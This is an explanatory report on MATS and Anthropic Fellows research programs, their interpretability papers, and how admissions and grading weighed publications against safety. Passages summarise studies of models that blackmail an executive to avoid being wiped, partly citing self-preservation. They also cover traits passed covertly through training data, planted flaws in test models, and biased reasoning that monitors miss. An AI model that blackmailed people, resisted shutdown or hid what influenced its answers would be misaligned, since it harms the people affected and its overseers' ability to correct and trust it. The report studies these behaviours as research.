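Resetting the direction made all three models tested worse at predicting their special training text. Two of them got better at predicting ordinary text, as would be expected if a constant bias toward cakes had been interfering. The third, a small Gemma model, got slightly worse at it, but training had changed its activity so much that resetting almost any direction did some harm.

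Mixing unrelated text into the special training mostly removed the traces. One unrelated example for every ten special ones already made a large difference, and with equal amounts the agents failed on average. But the models then learned the false facts less well, especially one Llama model. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace.

Safety researchers often test a new detection method on models with planted flaws. A method that finds the flaw in such a model may only be detecting that the flaw's subject is constantly active in the model's internal computation. Like the absorption paper, this finding counts against the critics' view, because fellows were checking whether their own community's experiments could be trusted. It also casts some doubt on earlier successes, including those of other fellows.

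### Traits that pass through number lists

Cloud and colleagues (2025) studied subliminal learning in a paper usually credited to the Anthropic Fellows Program. They told one model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. Then they trained a second model on the numbers, which contained no mention of cats. When asked for its favorite animal, the second model sometimes chose cats. Other traits passed from one model to the other in the same way.

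This work is about safety because AI companies train new models partly on text written by older ones, and they might not be able to remove an unwanted trait by deleting suspicious text. It is only partly interpretability research, because the main experiments examine what goes into the second model and how it behaves afterwards. Minder and colleagues added some evidence from inside the model. Without asking it any questions, their agent could tell from the activity differences that the model had learned a preference for cats.

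It is unclear how general the effect is. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also showed it in one open model from Alibaba's Qwen family. A different group later found it in a small Gemma model. For their tests, Minder and colleagues could find only one open model with a reliable preference. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, the low-compute fine-tuning method that Turner and Soligo used. If that's right, a company that trains all of a model's weights may face less risk. But OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't check whether LoRA explains the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, where it was most reliable.

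### Does self-preservation cause blackmail?

In a 2025 experiment, AI models played Alex, an agent that reads a company's email. The emails showed that the chief technology officer was going to wipe Alex at five o'clock and that he was having an affair. Many models threatened to expose the affair, and some wrote in their reasoning that their survival came first. A reader would naturally conclude that the wish to survive caused the blackmail.

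Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested that conclusion in *Thought Branches* without looking inside the models. They collected 20 examples from each of four open reasoning models in which the model decided on blackmail. For every sentence of the reasoning, they had the model continue 100 times from the point just before that sentence. If a sentence matters, the model should act differently when it writes something else there.

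A complication is that models often return to an idea. If a researcher removes a sentence about the affair, the model may bring up the affair two sentences later. The team therefore kept regenerating the text until the idea stayed away, and counted how many attempts that took. They then measured the importance of sentence *S* as

*D*_KL[*p*(action | *S*'s idea never appears) ‖ *p*(action | *S* is present)],

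where *D*_KL is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is zero if removing the idea changes nothing. With only two possible actions, a change from 50% to 53% would score about 0.002.

Sentences about self-preservation scored between 0.001 and 0.003. They were also the easiest to remove, disappearing for good after one to four attempts. Sentences in which the model planned what to do, such as emailing the officer about his affair, mattered more. Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation sentences are mostly justification after the fact.

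The models may have written about survival because of the prompt, which tells Alex to consider what its situation means for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. The researchers call their result a null finding and don't claim to have shown that models have no drive to preserve themselves. Such a drive could affect a model's choices without appearing in its written reasoning, and the researchers tested for it in only one story.

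The same project found a fault in earlier experiments on written reasoning. Researchers had often inserted their own sentence, such as an expression of doubt, to see whether the model changed course. In the blackmail story, about a quarter of these handwritten sentences had no immediate effect on the reasoning, compared with 11% of sentences with the same meaning that the team picked from the model's own possible continuations. Some of the model's own sentences eliminated blackmail, while the handwritten ones barely changed how often it happened. The earlier experiments may therefore have made written reasoning look less important than it is.

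The team also studied reasoning that omits what influenced the model's answer. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion, and selected 40 cases in which the hint worked but the model's reasoning didn't mention it. Then they removed the hint and gave the model that reasoning one sentence at a time. As they added sentences, the model became more likely to choose the hinted answer, usually gradually. People who monitor a model's reasoning for a single false statement may not find one, because the bias is slight and spread throughout the argument.

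Of the papers in the group, this one probably comes closest to the dangers safety researchers describe, and it uses the least interpretability in the original sense of the word. It shows the change of direction in Nanda's stream quite clearly. The method takes a lot of compute, since it needs 100 new answers for every sentence, but it needs no access to a model's internals and hardly any new theory, so it still suits a pair of fellows with a compute budget.

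### Who used the results

Most of these papers have a documented connection to a program, though its strength varies.

| Paper | Venue | Connection to a program | Safety question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoders | NeurIPS 2024 | MATS's entry for Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda lists the first two as fellows; acknowledgments name only other funders | None specific |
| Ferrando and colleagues | ICLR 2025 | MATS, in acknowledgments | Why models make up facts |
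| Hanna and colleagues | BlackboxNLP workshop, 2025 | Anthropic Fellows Program, in a footnote | None specific |
| Soligo and colleagues | ICLR 2026 | MATS lists Soligo and Turner as fellows on their earlier paper | Why misalignment spreads |
| Minder and colleagues | ICLR 2026 | MATS, in acknowledgments | Whether test models are realistic |
| Macar and colleagues | ICLR 2026 | MATS, in acknowledgments | What leads a model to blackmail |
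| Cloud and colleagues | Preprint, 2025 | Usually credited to the Anthropic Fellows Program | Whether training data can carry hidden traits |

Transcoders have spread beyond safety research into biology. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) used them to find circuits in AI models of cells, and *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* (ICML 2026) applied Anthropic's version to a protein model. Neither paper addresses AI safety, as one would expect of biology research, and the transcoder paper didn't include a specific safety aim for them to adopt.

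The first language model researchers to build on circuit tracing mostly worked outside universities. Neuronpedia describes a joint effort to replicate and extend the method by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and two independent groups, Decode and EleutherAI. This is more consistent with a separate research community than with safety researchers winning over academics.

Emergent misalignment has attracted academics who do keep the focus on safety. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, mostly from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and other institutes in Tübingen, presented work on it at ICML 2026. But they start from the discovery by Betley and colleagues, so their interest can't be credited to the fellows' later papers.

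A few examples aren't enough to tell how many university groups kept the safety questions and how many took only the methods. To find out, one could list the papers that cite the transcoder paper and the one by Minder and colleagues, keeping those with a first author at a university and no author in common with the original. Two people could then read a random 50 from each list and mark whether the experiments address a safety problem, ignoring remarks in the introduction. The counts would have limits, because the ICLR 2026 papers have had little time to gather citations and many citations are passing mentions. They would also depend on the original paper's subject, since researchers can easily use a transcoder without thinking about safety but can hardly study misaligned models without studying it.

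University researchers also wrote some of these papers themselves. Minder led the study of model organisms from EPFL in Switzerland, on a Swiss PhD fellowship. Ferrando and Obeso were at universities in Barcelona and Zurich when they studied models' made-up facts. Hanna was at the University of Amsterdam, and his paper with Piotrowski appeared at BlackboxNLP, an NLP workshop.

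## What the programs selected for and rewarded

Program records help show why fellows were selected and what they expected to gain by writing papers, which the papers themselves don't show. MATS has published far more of these records than the other programs have. If publishability guided MATS, it should have favored applicants who already had papers and subjects that produce them. Judgments about safety should instead have led it, at least sometimes, to settle for fewer papers for the sake of a safety goal.

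### Papers as a career obstacle

At the end of the winter 2023–24 program, MATS asked fellows what obstacles they faced to a successful career in AI safety research. More than 60% named their publication record, the most common answer, ahead of funding. The question was about safety careers, so fellows evidently thought safety employers wanted papers too.

The share of fellows who named their publication record as a barrier fell during the winter program, and MATS listed this among the barriers that the program had lowered. In the previous program the share rose, reaching 75% at the end of summer 2023 (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023). MATS suggested that the winter fellows had focused more deliberately on a publishable project, instead of changing direction repeatedly or doing work they couldn't publish. Staff who observed the fellows had the same impression. This is about as close as MATS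 comes to saying that fellows chose projects with publication in mind.

This explanation is only a guess. The winter fellows had ten weeks for research and the summer fellows had eight, so the winter group may have got further. Students also made up nearly half of the winter cohort and 30% of the summer one.

MATS also asked the winter mentors what each fellow could achieve within a year if they wanted to. Of the 56 fellows assessed, mentors thought 43 could write a first-author paper for a top conference, 23 could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team, and nine could found a safety research organization. Asking about top-conference papers shows that MATS treated them as a mark of success. The mentors may have been optimistic, since only 65% of that cohort had a publication of any kind in MATS's tracker by May 2026. But they were judging ability, and some fellows may not have wanted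 to write a paper.

MATS said it expected fellows in the extension to turn their projects into publications. In January 2026, Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that a fellow who finishes without a great deliverable still has a good line on their résumé, but that in many cases it won't be enough to get them a job.

Safety employers seem to agree. Kidd's team interviewed 31 lab leads and hiring managers and sorted the people they wanted into three types. "Connectors" turn theoretical arguments into new lines of research, "iterators" advance an existing line through experiments, and "amplifiers" manage other researchers. Most employers wanted iterators. Hardly any were hiring connectors, partly because the good ones tend to run organizations already. An iterator's work also fits easily into a conference paper, so a fellow who aims for a paper may be doing what a safety organization wants. This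 makes it hard to tell from fellows' behavior whether they were aiming for a paper or for the work safety organizations want.

### What MATS scored in applications

Publications counted in admissions too. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* lists four scores that reviewers gave applicants for the summer 2025 and winter 2026 cohorts: research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety. The weight of each score in the final decision is unclear.

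Of these scores, publication record was the best predictor of who would publish afterwards, and MATS recommends that future reviewers keep scoring it. The finding is partly circular, because people who have published before know how to do it and may arrive with papers under review. It also rests on few fellows. In the two groups that MATS analyzed, only ten of 21 and 13 of 87 had published. The scores said less about how fellows would do during the program. Together, all four explained only 16 to 18% of the variation in mentors' ratings, according to MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*

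Those ratings covered domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and "mission alignment" (roughly, whether the fellow shares the program's aims), so half of the rating was about safety. But mentors who rated a fellow highly on one quality usually did so on the others, and a single factor for overall quality accounted for 60 to 70% of the variation. A high score for mission alignment may therefore mostly reflect the mentor's approval of the fellow's experiments.

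For summer 2026, MATS replaced the four scores with a formula. In the empirical track, which includes most interpretability research, a language model graded each application and MATS calculated

*score* = 0.50·*mR* + 0.35·*T* + 0.15·*S*.

*R* is research skill and *S* is soft skills. *T* is technical execution, weighted 50% machine learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. The multiplier *m* is 1 if the applicant's experience directly matches the streams they applied to, 0.85 if it is in an adjacent area and 0.60 if it is distant. The roughly 600 applicants with the highest scores went on to the final stage. MATS set the weights by judgment and didn't fit them to data, as its *Are the composite weights right?* explains.

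Suppose an applicant scores 8 out of 10 for research, 6 for technical execution and 7 for soft skills. With directly relevant experience, the total is 4 + 2.1 + 1.05 = 7.15. With distant experience, it falls to 5.55, and even a perfect technical score would raise it only to 6.95. The formula has no separate term for publications or for caring about safety, but it strongly favors people who have already done similar research, which for most streams means research on safety or something close to it.

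In the first stage, MATS separately measured applicants' views on safety by asking them to rank a set of AI risks and scoring from 0 to 100 how closely each ranking matched a reference ordering. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* compares these scores with the lists that mentors later made of the applicants they wanted. Mentors listed 3.8% of applicants in the fifth that agreed least with the reference and 15.1% of those in the fifth that agreed most. By contrast, the number of types of safety experience an applicant reported, such as courses and research programs, predicted success barely better than chance.

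In that analysis, when an applicant who made a list was randomly paired with one who didn't, the successful applicant had the higher score 65% of the time across the whole pool and 61% in the final stage, with overlapping margins of error. Applicants who saw the risks as MATS did apparently kept an advantage to the end. The written summary plays down the score's effect in the final stage, but these numbers don't really support that.

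This is the best evidence in the admissions data that safety judgments mattered, but someone who had read widely about AI safety could guess the expected ordering without being worried about any of the risks. Well-read applicants may also have had better research experience, and MATS didn't adjust for that. While planning admissions for autumn 2026, MATS was examining how well mission alignment could be measured, and Chris Ackerman had written a memo arguing for stricter filtering. So Habryka isn't the only person worried that some fellows don't understand what the research is for.

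MATS selected partly for things that had little to do with papers or safety. Applicants who did well on its standard coding test were much more likely to get in, but among those admitted, test scores had almost no relationship to mentors' ratings. The test may be more useful than this suggests, because few people with low scores were admitted for comparison.

In summer 2026, 604 people applied to the eight interpretability streams outside Nanda's separate process, and 41 made it onto a mentor's list. Mathematical ability was the best predictor of who did, followed by research skill, according to MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*. Software engineering hardly mattered, though it was the best predictor for streams on AI control and oversight. Nanda tests applicants with a small research project, which a newcomer with no papers can pass.

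### Points for the safety argument

MATS gave the most weight to the safety argument when grading the research plans that fellows wrote halfway through the program. In winter 2023–24, alumni graded the plans out of 100, with up to 20 points for the threat model, 40 for the theory of change, and 40 for the planned activities and outputs. A plan for a very publishable project with no safety argument could therefore score at most 40. The median scores on the three parts were 15, 32 and 32.

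The grades helped decide who could continue into the extension phase. MATS had also designed the plan around the Long-Term Future Fund's application form. Many fellows reused parts of their plans to apply to the fund, which supported 30 of the 42 who applied. So fellows usually had to convince someone that their research would make AI safer before they got the time and money to finish a paper.

Fellows may have made that case for projects they had chosen for other reasons, since they wrote the plans after weeks of research. At the start of the program, 69% felt unconfident about submitting a grant proposal, and by the end 82% felt confident. Yet of the four research skills they rated, fellows reported improving least at constructing a theory of change. Perhaps they got better at presenting a safety argument without getting much better at thinking one through, or they may just have become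 familiar with the proposal format. The reasons for the research counted for less at the final presentations, where listeners gave up to 50 points for what the fellow had done, 30 for why and 20 for style.

Later cohorts also wrote research plans, which were graded under different schemes. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* correlates the grades with later outcomes.

| Cohort | Plan grade and mentor's rating | Plan grade and having published |
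|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Summer 2025 | 0.11 | −0.03 |
| Winter 2026 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Fellows with low grades and fellows with high grades published at about the same rate. If publishable projects tended to be bad for safety, the fellows with low grades should have published more. The result therefore counts against the strongest form of the critics' argument, in which fellows must choose between relevance and a paper. A persuasive safety plan didn't help fellows publish either. But with no more than 100 fellows in each comparison, a real correlation of 0.2 in either direction could go unnoticed, and most of the winter 2026 fellows hadn't had time to publish. The grades also combine the safety argument with the practical plan, so a low grade might only mean an unrealistic timetable.

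### Interpretability's share of the program

MATS's decision to reduce interpretability's share is a better test because the subject was popular. Mechanistic interpretability featured in 37% of the talks at the end of winter 2023–24, compared with about a fifth of projects the summer before. MATS considered this too much and announced that it would take fewer mentors in the subject and more in evaluations, scalable oversight and AI control (the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm).

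Interpretability was still attracting people when MATS announced this cutback. MATS noted strong interest among prospective fellows and mentors, and Saphra and Wiegreffe saw university researchers adopting the "mechanistic" label as students and funders sought it out. A program aiming for as many conference papers as possible would have had little reason to cut back.

MATS had about 60 fellows in a field that it put at roughly 500 technical researchers, so it worried that backing too many mentors with one style of research might accidentally steer the whole field. It also saw less point in supporting mentors who could already recruit through a university. By that reasoning, MATS had less need to support interpretability as it became more popular elsewhere. MATS's stated criteria for choosing mentors included risk reduction, the chance of opening up a new approach, and experience in research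 and mentoring, but not how many papers a stream was likely to produce.

| Cohort | What MATS counted | Interpretability's share |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Final projects | About 20% (mechanistic only) |
| Winter 2023–24 | Final talks | 52% (37% mechanistic) |
| Winter 2024–25 | Mentor applicants | 28% |
| Winter 2024–25 | Accepted mentors | 18% |
| Winter 2024–25 | Fellows | 23% |
| January 2026 | Probably mentors | 26% |
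| Summer 2026 | Empirical streams, without Nanda's | 8 of 34 |

In winter 2024–25, interpretability had a higher share of MATS fellows than of mentors because its mentors took slightly larger groups than average. Oversight and control gained the most in mentor selection, making up 21% of mentor applicants but 29% of accepted mentors. MATS's page for the cohort says this rebalancing was deliberate. But the outside advisors in its "chain of trust" also rated every applicant, and MATS hasn't published their ratings by subject. The advisors may have caused some of the cut to interpretability by giving its applicants lower scores.

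The cut was partly reversed within a year. In January 2026, answering a question about mentors, Kidd put interpretability at 26%. That was up from 18% if he was counting mentors, or from 23% if he was counting fellows. Evaluations had 27%, oversight and control 18%, agency (mostly the theory of agents and how they cooperate) 12%, governance 10% and security 9%. With Nanda's stream added, interpretability had nine of the 35 streams in the summer 2026 count, again about a quarter. Its share of the whole program was lower, because that count leaves out policy and other non-empirical streams. Interpretability's share peaked in one unusual winter and then settled at about half that level.

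Later cohorts will be harder to compare because MATS now sorts its streams by the kind of work, and interpretability no longer has its own track.

### Nanda's "pragmatic" interpretability

What counts as interpretability has also changed, which the percentages don't show. Researchers with the older, "ambitious" aim wanted to reverse-engineer models as completely as possible. Nanda's approach is now "pragmatic", which means starting from a safety problem and using whatever method works. MATS's examples of such problems include detecting deception, explaining why a model did something alarming, and stopping models from recognizing that they are being tested. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind also publicly adopted the pragmatic approach in late 2025.

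Some projects in Nanda's stream, such as the blackmail study, don't examine the models' internals. If MATS includes such projects in its 26%, work on internals has shrunk more than the table suggests.

Nanda seems to have changed direction for safety reasons. His fellows were getting sparse autoencoder papers into top conferences when his team gave that research lower priority, and a mentor interested only in publications would have had good reason to continue. But he might have had to move on soon anyway, because reviewers would probably have lost interest in new autoencoder designs once simple probes had matched them. Pragmatic projects also suit conferences. Conmy's stream, for example, tests interpretability methods on safety problems by building benchmarks and comparing the methods with simple baselines, which reviewers tend to ask for.

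Some people think the field is giving up on full understanding too early. Kidd's interviewer, Nathan Labenz, asked him whether there was room for researchers who "really want to understand everything". Kidd thought there was plenty. He said much of the field's money and effort goes into a plan to build AI systems that speed up safety research more than AI development in general. Such systems might do decades of work in a short time. A project that people alone would finish in 2063 could then be finished much sooner, and any groundwork people do now would make it easier to hand over to the AI systems.

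The argument depends on whether AI systems can do research that calls for good judgment before they become dangerous. Kidd acknowledged a strong camp that thinks they can't, because any system capable enough to help would already be a threat. If that camp is right, this shortcut won't be available for ambitious interpretability.

The pragmatic approach also has a weakness, because it limits researchers to problems they can study on current models. Kidd said that people might be in the "calm before the storm", and that later AI systems might develop stable long-term goals that today's messier models lack. Methods that fellows have tested only on today's models might then fail when they are most needed. Ambitious researchers hope to understand models well enough to notice such a change, but they might not succeed either.

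MATS still supports ambitious interpretability research. Its summer 2026 streams included one at the Alignment Research Center, which is looking for a mathematical way to explain what neural networks do. Kidd also named mentors from two small research groups, Timaeus and Simplex, and described their work as promising long shots.

### Subjects that lead to fewer papers

The subjects that gained from the cut also produce successful papers. Among the research from winter 2024–25, MATS lists a test of AI control methods on 257 system administration tasks and a benchmark for scalable oversight. It also lists a study of whether models' written reasoning reflects how they reach their answers, which has 121 citations, and the original emergent misalignment paper by Betley and colleagues, which has 127. One of that paper's eight authors, Daniel Tan, was a MATS fellow. For summer 2024, MATS highlights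 an accepted paper on manipulation and deception in models trained on user feedback.

Evaluations, the largest subject in January 2026, consist mostly of designing tests and scoring models on them, so they suit benchmarks at least as well as sparse autoencoders did. MATS moved places from interpretability to evaluations, which showed that it wasn't just following the fashion in interpretability, but the move probably didn't lead to many fewer papers.

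Kidd said policy research focuses less on preprints and more on turning technical findings into something policymakers can use. Yet governance has kept about the same share of MATS for two years, even though the selection committee, which now has 20 to 40 members, tends to give governance researchers relatively low ratings. MATS sets minimum numbers and makes some picks for diversity. Agency research probably also leads to fewer machine learning papers than evaluations do. Governance and agency together made up 22% of the program in January 2026, and MATS could have had more conference papers by giving those places to evaluations or interpretability.

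In the rest of the program, conferences accept most of the research that advisors rate highly, so the share of such research is weak evidence of whether advisors' judgment or publishability mattered more. MATS could separate their effects by looking at returning mentors. It decides how many fellows each mentor gets partly from ratings by advisors, research managers and former fellows, and it tracks what those fellows publish. If, among mentors with similar ratings, those whose earlier fellows had published more were given more fellows, then publishability influenced MATS beyond its judgment of the research.
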